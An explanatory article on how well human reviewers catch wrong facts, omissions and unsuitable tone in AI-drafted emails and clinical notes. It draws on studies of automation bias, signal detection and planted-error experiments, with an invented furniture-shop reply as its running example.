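# Whether people catch factual and tonal errors in AI-drafted text they review

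## What it means to catch an error in a draft

Many email programs, customer-service systems and medical record systems now contain an AI system that drafts replies to incoming messages. A person, called the reviewer, reads each draft and decides whether to send, edit or discard it. Organisations that use these tools count on reviewers to catch mistakes before a reply is sent, and how often they do is an empirical question. Researchers in aviation and medicine asked much the same question about other machines long before software could write emails, and much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from their work.

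An invented example gives an idea of what there is to find. Mrs Ellison has written to a furniture shop to ask when her bookcase will arrive and whether she can return it. The shop's AI system drafts this reply for Tom, in customer service, to check:

> Hiya Maggie! Great news, your bookcase will be with you on 12 June. If it doesn't suit the room, send it back within 30 days and we'll refund you in full. Shout if you need anything! Tom

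The shop's order system gives the delivery date as 19 June. The shop refunds furniture only if the customer has not assembled it. Mrs Ellison began her letter by complaining that the shop had already missed one delivery date, and signed it "Yours sincerely, Margaret Ellison".

The date is a factual error, a statement in the draft that conflicts with the record or the world. Tom needs the record to see it, because a wrong date looks the same as a right one. The missing condition on refunds is an omission, something the message needed to say but didn't. Tom has to know the refund policy already to notice it, because nothing in the draft points to it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is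 absent. It reports omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences and invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. The percentages have different denominators, but omissions made up most of the errors. A doctor can check the note against the conversation it came from, but someone reviewing an email often has only their own idea of what a complete answer would contain.

A tonal error is wording whose warmth, formality or force does not suit the recipient or the occasion, such as "Hiya Maggie". Tom can see this error only if he knows something about Mrs Ellison, because the same greeting would be fine for a regular customer who signs off as Maggie. Two competent reviewers may disagree about the greeting, since they cannot check its tone against a record.

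The categories overlap a little. Without its condition, the refund sentence is a promise the shop will not keep, which is close to a false statement. It counts as an omission because adding the condition fixes it.

### Reading, suspecting, checking, correcting

To correct the date, Tom has to read the passage, suspect the date is wrong, check it against a source and change it. He can fail at any step.

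Reading fails when Tom skips from the greeting to the sign-off, or when he approves the message from a preview that cuts it short. A failure of suspicion is harder to notice. Tom reads "12 June" and doesn't doubt it, because the date is plausible and appears where he expects one. The missing refund condition leaves nothing on the screen to doubt, so he has to remember what such replies usually include. Checking fails when he doesn't bother to log in to the separate order system, when he opens the wrong one of Mrs Ellison's two orders, or when he compares the draft with a document that contains the same mistake. Even if the check succeeds, he can get the correction wrong by typing 19 July. He may also notice the greeting but decide to leave it. The effect on the customer is the same as if he hadn't noticed, and it lowers the catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers find and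 correct before the text goes out.

The sent email looks the same whichever step of the review failed, so researchers need a record of the review itself to find out which one did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study that tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers across 60 examinations. For cancers that the AI system had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the system. Incorrect prompts from the system also changed where the readers looked, so part of the loss seems to begin at the reading step, before they judge any particular spot. The study was small, its test set contained more errors than readers would see in a clinic, and searching an X-ray differs from reading a paragraph.

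### What planted errors can measure

Nobody can count the wrong dates in a shop's sent messages just by reading them, because a message with a wrong date can look the same as one with the right date. Experimenters therefore put known mistakes, called planted errors, into some of a set of drafts. They give reviewers the whole set, along with the records they would have at work. Because the experimenters know where the planted errors are, they can count how many remain after review. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which doctors received 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors.

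Planting errors in a draft has weaknesses: the errors can vary in importance, and a reviewer can catch some from their wording without checking any facts. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a language model to write 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers, in order to test AI reviewing systems rather than people. When the model worked on randomly chosen sentences, it sometimes contradicted a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor technical detail, so they mapped each paper's claims and graded every error by its distance from the main ones. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% did not follow from the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

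The team's system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, but only 26% of the real mistakes that had led authors to withdraw papers, even under lenient scoring. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which the system was not built for, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to awkward wording. In an email, an experimenter can plant a wrong date without a trace by changing one digit, while deleting a condition is more likely to leave a visible gap.

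Experimenters also plant more errors than reviewers meet in ordinary work, because a study with one bad draft in 500 would need thousands of readings to observe a handful of misses. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong; for inexperienced readers the figures were 80% and 20%. Sánchez objects that 12 in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions mislead even experts, but not how often this will happen in a hospital. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire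 on trust in machines, cites a study in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable. Frequent errors may therefore make participants more alert, so that experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

Participants also know that someone is studying them. The results don't show whether this makes them check more carefully than they would in their ordinary work, or less carefully because a missed error won't affect a real customer.

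All this makes a catch rate from an experiment a poor forecast of the catch rate in an office. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. If the experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups that review the same drafts under different conditions, both groups face the same awkward wording and the same large number of errors, so a difference in their catch rates is probably due to the conditions.

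### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate

A reviewer who distrusts and checks every sentence will catch nearly every error but send very little. A false alarm is a correct passage that a reviewer treats as wrong. Each one takes Tom at least a minute to check in the order system, and at worst he replaces a correct date with a wrong one. If he changes "Shout if you need anything" to "Do get in touch" only because he prefers the wording, he has neither caught an error nor raised a false alarm. A log of edits includes changes like this, so on its own it is weak evidence that reviewers are finding mistakes.

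Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 drafts, 20 of which contain an error. Reviewer A flags 12 of the 20 bad drafts and 8 of the 80 sound ones, while Reviewer B flags 16 of the bad drafts and 20 of the sound ones. If each reviewer corrects every error they flag, B has the higher catch rate, at 80% to A's 60%. But A judges more of the drafts correctly, at 84% to B's 76%. Neither measure shows which reviewer is better at telling bad drafts from sound ones.

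Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint sound, separates how well people detect something from how readily they report it. These figures mix the two. EBSCO's *Signal detection theory* gives the example of two listeners who hear equally well but score differently. One says yes only when certain, and so misses some sounds but raises few false alarms. The other says yes whenever there could conceivably be a sound.

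Applied to drafts, the theory assumes that each draft arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, that bad drafts arouse more of it on average, and that the reviewer flags a draft when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average for bad drafts and the average for sound ones, in units of the spread around each average:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

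The hit rate is the share of bad drafts the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts they flag. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. For A, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and for B it is 0.84 − (−0.67), also about 1.5.

The criterion c measures the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, defines c as minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

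| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts flagged, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Sound drafts flagged, of 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 (25%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Criterion c | 0.51 | −0.08 |

B is more suspicious than A and no more discerning. A manager who told A to be as wary as B would gain four catches and pay for them with twelve false alarms, or three for each catch. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a wrong delivery date costs the shop. It also depends on the base rate, the share of drafts that contain an error before anyone reviews them. If only 2 drafts in 100 were bad and both reviewers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, each extra catch would cost about 37 false alarms. (The base rate also affects how many errors are left after review.)

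With only 20 bad drafts, d′ is a rough estimate. One more catch by A would raise it from 1.53 to 1.67, so small differences between reviewers mean little. The measure also assumes that reviewers' suspicion varies as much among bad drafts as among sound ones, and it requires agreement on which drafts are bad. A date can be checked against the order system, but there is no equally definitive check for a greeting.

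*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used the theory to measure how well participants could validate information an AI system had extracted, a task similar to checking the date in Tom's draft. Error detection changed with the information participants received beforehand and with how the task presented information on screen, so a reviewer's score depends partly on the layout of the task.

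### Automation bias, complacency and lack of knowledge

If Tom sends an AI-drafted email with the wrong date in it, his manager may well say that Tom trusted the AI too much. That criticism could mean two different things, and it could also be mistaken.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over available evidence that contradicts it. Tom has the order open beside the draft, sees 19 June, and sends 12 June anyway because he supposes the AI system has newer information. Complacency is checking a machine less because it has usually been right. If Tom is complacent, he never opens the order, because the last two hundred drafts had the right date. Lack of knowledge is a different cause of missed errors. A new employee who has never heard of the rule about assembled furniture will let the refund sentence through however much he distrusts the software, and would do the same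 if a colleague had written it.

Published definitions differ on where automation bias ends and complacency begins. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for confirmatory evidence, which includes some of what others call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* counts a person as complacent only if they are monitoring an automated system, check it less often than some norm requires, and fail as a result. The norm matters because a skipped check is not always a lapse. If the AI system got one date wrong in 100,000, opening the order every time might not be a good use of Tom's time.

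*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. It found them in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The distinction is still useful in an office. Displaying an order record next to the draft may help a reviewer who would not have looked it up, but it will help much less if the reviewer sees the right date in the record and still defers to the draft.

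Experimenters can separate deference from ignorance by giving reviewers the right answer and changing only the supposed source of the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair grade, which anyone could work out from the list, was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. A randomly assigned label attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

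When the grade of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and about 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. A regression estimated the label's effect at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically detectable difference. A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would have been 3 points off. Even when it was labelled as a colleague's and they could see the answers, teachers finished nearly half that far from the fair grade, so most of the error occurred without the AI label. Similarly, in a medical experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

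## How many wrong facts and omissions reviewers find

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to everyday draft review. In this simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area answered messages of the kind that patients send through a clinic's website. The simulation included 18 AI-drafted replies, four of them faulty, which the physicians could edit before "sending" them.

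Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. AI systems also make serious errors that no experimenter planted. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of messages from invented cancer patients in which about 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

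According to PcMED Project, the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the ketoacidosis. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why the others missed it, since primary care physicians learn to recognise the condition and the child's symptoms were in the message.

Some of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent the faulty drafts exactly as the AI system had written them. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. An edited draft therefore hasn't necessarily been properly reviewed.

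Nineteen of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental effort, 15 considered them safe to use and 14 considered them accurate. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But only one physician had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient a message with an error in it. Reviewers don't know about the mistakes they miss, so an employer can't detect those mistakes with a satisfaction survey.

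A sample of 20 physicians gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If seven of the 20 catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for similar physicians runs from about 18% to 57%, and if five do, from about 11% to 47%. Even at 57%, reviewers would miss more than four errors in ten. The small number of errors is a more serious weakness, because four mistakes can't represent everything that goes wrong in AI drafts. A more conspicuous misspelling might have produced a very different figure. The study is good evidence that competent professionals can miss most of the errors in a short batch of drafts, but poor evidence that the catch rate for drafts in general is one third. It is even weaker evidence of the rate in a shop or an insurance office, where the facts are simpler but the reviewers often have less training.

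### Which drafts clinicians use

Physicians in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but in a real clinic they can ignore a draft and write their own reply. Hu and colleagues found that clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts in studies with working medical record systems. In one of those studies, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

Clinicians might still protect patients by choosing the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,570 patient messages from Stanford Health Care. A language model checked the draft reply to each message for errors and sorted them into 59 categories. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded 1,438. The model found 36 errors in the used drafts, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 in the discarded ones, or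 0.69 per draft.

Some kinds of error were much rarer in the drafts that clinicians used. Incomplete answers to the patient's question were 8.0 percentage points less frequent, information from the wrong patient's record 2.4 points and a wrong name in the greeting 2.3 points. Drafts that lacked empathy were also rarer. A few clinical errors were slightly more frequent: failure to send the patient for more urgent care (by 1.1 points), departures from clinical guidelines (0.9), missing advice on when to seek further help (0.4) and omitted alternative diagnoses (0.3). Chen and colleagues had expected such a pattern, in which obvious flaws deter clinicians from using a draft and subtle ones go unnoticed.

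The increases are too small to support this idea, though it is plausible. One draft is 0.76% of 132, so a couple of drafts could account for the largest increase. If the percentages are shares of errors rather than of drafts, a single error could account for it, since one in 36 is 2.8%. The checker also isn't accurate enough to measure such small differences, and a different one could easily have found decreases instead. When a physician independently labelled 100 of the messages, the checker found 58% of the specific errors the physician had marked, and only 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's.

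The overall difference between used and discarded drafts is more reliable, although it also rests on a smaller number of drafts than the error totals suggest. The 1,025 errors in the whole sample came from only 307 drafts. If drafts with errors averaged the same number of errors in both groups, about 11 of the used drafts (8%) and about 296 of the discarded ones (21%) contained an error. Random mistakes by the checker would tend to narrow this gap, so they are unlikely to have created it.

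The drafts clinicians used could contain fewer errors than the ones they discarded even if nobody checked the facts. The checker found errors in only 307 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the discarded drafts had none that it could find. Clinicians must have rejected those for other reasons, such as length or a preference for their own words. They may also have used drafts mainly for simple requests, which an AI system is less likely to get wrong.

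The checker also examined the AI system's original drafts, so clinicians may have corrected some of the 36 errors before sending. The Stanford figures therefore describe which drafts clinicians chose to start from, while Biro and colleagues measured the errors that remained in the finished message. Office workers may benefit from the same kind of selection if they can ignore drafts, but perhaps not if they have to clear a queue of them.

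### Who corrected the dictated notes

A much more encouraging result comes from medical notes that physicians dictated to speech recognition software. Human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which O'Kane and colleagues cite as evidence that review makes a meaningful difference. The original study shows that people other than the clinicians made most of the corrections, although O'Kane and colleagues cite it in a discussion of how clinicians edit and approve drafts, which suggests that clinicians made them.

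Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. The software turned each recording into text, a professional medical transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and checked all three versions of the note against it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

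| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error, of 217 | Clinically significant errors | Errors of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians then removed about half of those that were left, and 29% of the remaining errors of all kinds. (These are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce errors.)

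Transcriptionists edit text for a living, and they worked with the recording. Few people who review AI-drafted email have that training or a complete source to compare the draft with. The signing physicians are a closer match to email reviewers, because they had other work to do and were given text that someone else had prepared. But they had dictated the notes themselves and could recognise a sentence they had never spoken. Tom didn't write the reply to Mrs Ellison, so he has no such memory to check it against.

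Speech recognition errors are also often easier to spot than a wrong date. The study's examples include "cereal" for "serial" and "Academy" for "Camry", which a reader can notice without hearing the recording. But the software also turned a dose of Rapamune, a drug that suppresses the immune system, into the same dose of verapamil, a heart drug. That mistake is closer to those in AI-drafted email, because the sentence still makes sense.

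It is unclear how long the reviewers spent on the notes. Half of the notes came back from the transcriptionist within about an hour of dictation, and the median time between a note's return and the physician's signature was 23 hours and 25 minutes, but both intervals include time when the note was waiting. Some of the physicians can't have read very closely. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank surrounded by question marks for the physician to fill in. These marks are easy to see, yet 16 of the signed notes still contained them, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

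Finding errors is difficult even for people who have no other task. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators mark the errors in the notes and checked their agreement on 33 versions. Each annotator missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked involved minor changes to everyday words, but about a fifth concerned clinical information.

### Planted errors in reports and office documents

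In some experiments, reviewers caught a far larger share of errors than Biro's physicians did. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes one by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%.

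Two differences probably account for much of the gap. The radiologists' task was to find errors, whereas a physician with an inbox is trying to answer patients, and checking the draft is only part of that. Some of the planted errors were also visible in the text alone, such as a misspelled word or a report that mentions the left knee in one sentence and the right knee in the next. No one has run the two experiments with the same errors and different instructions, so how much each difference matters is unknown. A manager who tells Tom to look for mistakes may well raise his catch rate, but can't predict by how much from the radiologists' 80% or 90%.

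In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used documents closer to ordinary office work. They recruited 214 people online to review AI output for five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a revision of council minutes and a news summary. For each task, participants saw the source material, the AI system's plan and a draft based on the plan. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans and let it carry over into the draft. The plan for the product analysis had an incorrect step, the plan for the council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for the news summary had irrelevant steps. Participants wrote feedback on each draft and knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

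Reviewers were generally less accurate when the draft contained an error than when it was sound. In signal detection terms, this fits a reluctance to flag errors. The finding is uncertain because the statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants gives the opposite result. That model also reverses the ranking of the experiment's groups, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in one of the two analyses. The study also cannot show whether a missing step is harder to notice than an incorrect one, because each kind of error appeared in a different document. Ghosh and colleagues make no claim about which was harder to detect.

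*AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes a study in which the software company Atlassian had 903 office workers evaluate a proposal to reduce IT support requests by building a self-help site. Atlassian put two flaws in the proposal: it had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests. Some participants read a rough version, while others read one that an AI tool had polished. Those who read the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure.

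These percentages compare two groups and don't show the catch rate in either. A 22% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to 7.8%. Polishing the text reduced the catch rate slightly more for the omission than for the other flaw, but one flaw of each kind is too few to generalise from. Both flaws were also weaknesses in the proposal's reasoning, which a reader can find only by thinking about whether the plan would work. That takes a different skill from looking up a delivery date when reviewing an email.

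### References that don't exist

A fabricated reference is one of the easiest factual errors to check, since the reviewer only has to search for the title. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University nursing professor who leads a team developing AI for health care, still submitted a paper containing one. Topaz routinely used AI tools to improve the grammar and formatting of papers, and this time the tool inserted an invented source. The journal asked about it a few weeks later. Topaz knew that language models make up references, but he probably didn't suspect an invented one here, because someone who asks for better grammar has little reason to expect a new source.

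Topaz and colleagues later audited 97 million references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Not every fabricated reference came from an AI system, though the increase followed the spread of AI writing tools. Most of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references among dozens of real ones, which suggests oversight more than fraud.

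The audit counts the references that got past authors, peer reviewers and editors. Nobody knows how many others the authors deleted before submission, so the audit can't provide a catch rate. Authors may be checking as carefully as they did in 2023 but have more AI-written references to check. The audit does show that an error that takes a minute to look up can pass through several expert reviews and then stay in print.

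The same mistake has become common in courts. By 9 June 2026, according to Law Gazette (2026), a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin contained 1,598 decisions in cases where generative AI had invented content, mostly fabricated citations. David Howorth, a director of the document software company Avvoka, observed there that this is the most obvious kind of AI error, because a cited rule either exists or doesn't. The lawyers who filed the documents missed it, but opposing lawyers and judges have good reason to look up the authorities cited. A customer given a wrong delivery date isn't in the habit of checking it and will probably wait at home on the wrong day. The database is also bound to favour errors that someone can find, because if a lawyer relies on an AI draft that omits the most important precedent, there is no fake case for a judge to discover.

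### Why omissions are hard to see

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that a lawyer can check a quotation or citation against a legal database, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research that the AI system was supposed to do. It concludes that reviewing the output cannot fulfil the lawyer's duty, even in principle.

Experiments with AI reviewers support the idea that omissions are especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

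Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI systems that compare clinical notes with a transcript of the consultation. They paired each note with a copy in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. Counting ties as half, eight versions of the AI checker rated the original above the flawed copy in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, and in 50% to 63% when a fact was removed. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that a checker asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to verify.

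The same reasoning seems to apply to people, but there is little evidence that it does. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. They infer that people do miss omissions, but no more often than other errors. With only four faulty drafts, the study is weak evidence that people find the two equally hard to catch, but it is enough to cast doubt on a confident claim that omissions are much harder.

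The dictated notes don't settle the matter either. Reviewers may have overlooked lost words, which rose from 34.7% of the errors in the software's output to 40.5% of those in the signed notes. But physicians reduced the number of lost words by 24%, compared with 18% for added words and 41% for words the software had misheard. An omission can escape notice when the remaining text still makes sense. One physician dictated an instruction to take oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a complete and plausible instruction to take the drug every four hours, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put the phrase back.

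Part of the disagreement may arise because some omissions are much harder to find than others. If Mrs Ellison asks when her bookcase will arrive and the draft discusses only returns, Tom can find the gap by checking the draft against the questions in her letter. In the Stanford data, incomplete answers to the patient's question fell more than any other category in the drafts clinicians used, which is consistent with clinicians noticing this sort of gap.

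The ketoacidosis omission was harder to catch, because the physician had to work out from the symptoms in the message that the reply needed to send the child for urgent care. The refund condition is harder still, because Mrs Ellison never mentioned assembling the bookcase. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about clinicians, who would have to go beyond the patient's question and apply a checklist unprompted. On this view, *From Process to Evidence* is right about the missing precedent but too pessimistic about the unanswered question. Researchers have not yet planted both kinds of omission in the same set of emails to measure how much the difference matters.

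A partial omission may be harder to catch than a complete one. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they examined in sound clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they deleted one full statement of a fact and left another in place, their best ordinary AI checker did barely better than guessing. They didn't test people on these notes, but Tom's draft is somewhat similar. It mentions refunds, so a reviewer going through a mental list of topics could tick that one off.

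Reviewers also need to agree on what a message has to include. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 53 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had material discrepancies, 10.7 on average, and missing facts were the most common kind. Many of these omissions need not be mistakes, because a useful note is shorter than the conversation it records. The same is true of email. If Tom added every condition in the shop's returns policy, Mrs Ellison might not read as far as the delivery date. A catch rate for omissions therefore depends on who decided what was necessary, so equally careful reviewers could have very different rates in two studies with different standards.

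O'Kane and colleagues report that 16.7% of omissions in clinical notes could cause major harm if nobody corrected them, compared with 44% of invented sentences. But the recipient, like the reviewer, is unlikely to catch an omission. A journal queried Topaz's reference because it had a reference to look up. Mrs Ellison may question 12 June if the shop has already told her 19 June, but she can't question a returns condition she has never heard of, and will learn of it only when she tries to return an assembled bookcase.

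## Whether reviewers notice the wrong tone

Mrs Ellison will notice at once that a stranger has called her Maggie, though she can't know that Tom's reply is missing a returns condition. She is the best judge of the reply's tone, but she sees it only after Tom has sent it, so he has to predict her reaction. He can't check that prediction in the order system.

This makes a catch rate for tone hard to measure. An experimenter can plant a factual error by changing 19 June to 12 June, but changing "Dear Mrs Ellison" to "Hiya Maggie" creates a tonal error only if the customer minds. Experts who judge on her behalf often disagree. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025), two physicians assessed 201 AI-drafted replies to patients against a standard for good medical communication. They worked out their criteria together on the first half of the drafts and judged the rest separately.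 Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones. On whether they would use each draft, their agreement for general messages was only 0.26. The criteria covered information as well as tone, so these figures don't isolate disagreement about tone.

### Four kinds of tonal error

A draft can be too informal, like "Hiya Maggie!" to Mrs Ellison, or too formal, like "Dear Sir or Madam, we acknowledge receipt of your correspondence" to a regular customer who signs off as Maggie. *Professional Status and Norm Violation in Email Collaboration* (Axtell, Moser and McGoldrick, 2019) notes that people expect letters to be formal and text messages to be informal, while email falls in between, with no firm norms. *"I get u". People correctly interpret the tone of text messages and emails* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025)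 cites research in which breaking a social norm, for instance by opening with "Hi" and no name, harmed recipients' opinion of lower-status senders more than of higher-status ones.

A draft can also be too cold or too warm. "Your bookcase will arrive on 19 June" is accurate but cold as a reply to someone who has just complained about a missed delivery. "We are absolutely heartbroken about your bookcase" overdoes the sympathy. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) studied the short replies that email programs suggest. In their opening example, a supervisor asks what the recipient thought of a presentation, and the unsuitable replies include "It was amazing!", "LOL" and "It was terrible". The people they interviewed raised problems with replies that were too positive, assumed someone's gender or didn't fit the culture.

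Unintended force makes a message sound harsher or more urgent than the sender intends. Tom may mean "You need to confirm by noon tomorrow" as a helpful reminder, while Mrs Ellison reads it as an ultimatum. The timing of a message can also add force. Giurge's *The Email Urgency Bias* found that people who receive non-urgent work emails outside working hours overestimate how quickly the sender expects an answer. A draft that seems relaxed when Tom reads it on Friday afternoon may therefore seem pushy if he sends it on Saturday.

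Finally, a draft may not sound like the person who sends it. Suppose Tom, who writes short, plain emails, sends the colleague at the next desk a message that ends "I look forward to our continued collaboration". The line would suit many recipients, but this colleague knows how Tom writes and may wonder what is wrong. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) cites research that lists three important elements of an email: structural parts such as greetings, a fit with the user's intent and the context, and a match with the user's personal tone. Tom should find this error the easiest of the four to recognise, because it depends more on his own habits than on the recipient's.

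*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper on answering email by phone, quotes Robertson and colleagues' finding that users amended "a large fraction" of suggested replies. A count of edits doesn't show what share of the errors people caught. A short reply such as "LOL" is also much easier to judge than a misplaced sentence in the middle of a long, polite draft.

### Senders overestimate how clear their tone is

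Because Tom knows what he wants to say, he may not notice how the draft sounds. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Kruger and colleagues reported five experiments suggesting that people believe they communicate better by email than they do. In one, as Pollmann and Roos describe it, participants emailed five jokes to another participant and predicted how funny that person would find them. The senders strongly overestimated how funny the jokes would seem.

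Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. A person who means a sentence as a joke "hears" it as one when rereading it, but the recipient has only the words. Rereading the message more carefully may not help, because the sender hears the same intended tone each time.

The participants who sent jokes knew what they meant by them, but a reviewer may not have had a meaning in mind before reading the draft. If Tom asks the AI system for a friendly reminder, he is likely to hear "You need to confirm by noon tomorrow" as friendly. If the system drafts a reply before he has thought about the message, he reads it more like an outsider and may notice that it sounds sharp. Even then, he knows that the shop regrets the missed delivery, and Mrs Ellison can't tell that from a reply that doesn't say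 so. The experiments don't show how much of the senders' overconfidence carries over to someone reviewing words they didn't write.

No direct replication of the five experiments seems to have appeared, but later work tested the same idea in other ways. Riordan and Trichtinger's *Overconfidence at the Keyboard* describes three experiments, with 50, 50 and 70 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, participants in one experiment wrote emails meant to evoke a particular emotion and sent them to friends and strangers, who rated them for eight basic emotions. Friends were no more accurate than strangers, although the writers expected them to be. Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Riordan said that readers could tell a writer was angry but not how angry.

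Familiarity may even make a sender less careful. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue that closeness leads people to overestimate how well they communicate with friends. Power may have a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science also describes an experiment by Galinsky and colleagues in which 42 students predicted how a friend would read an email that called a terrible restaurant "marvelous". Those who had first written about a time when they had power over others were more likely to assume that the friend would recognise the sarcasm. The experiment did not test whether a real recipient would recognise it, but it gives some reason to doubt that a manager is the best person to check the tone of emails to junior staff.

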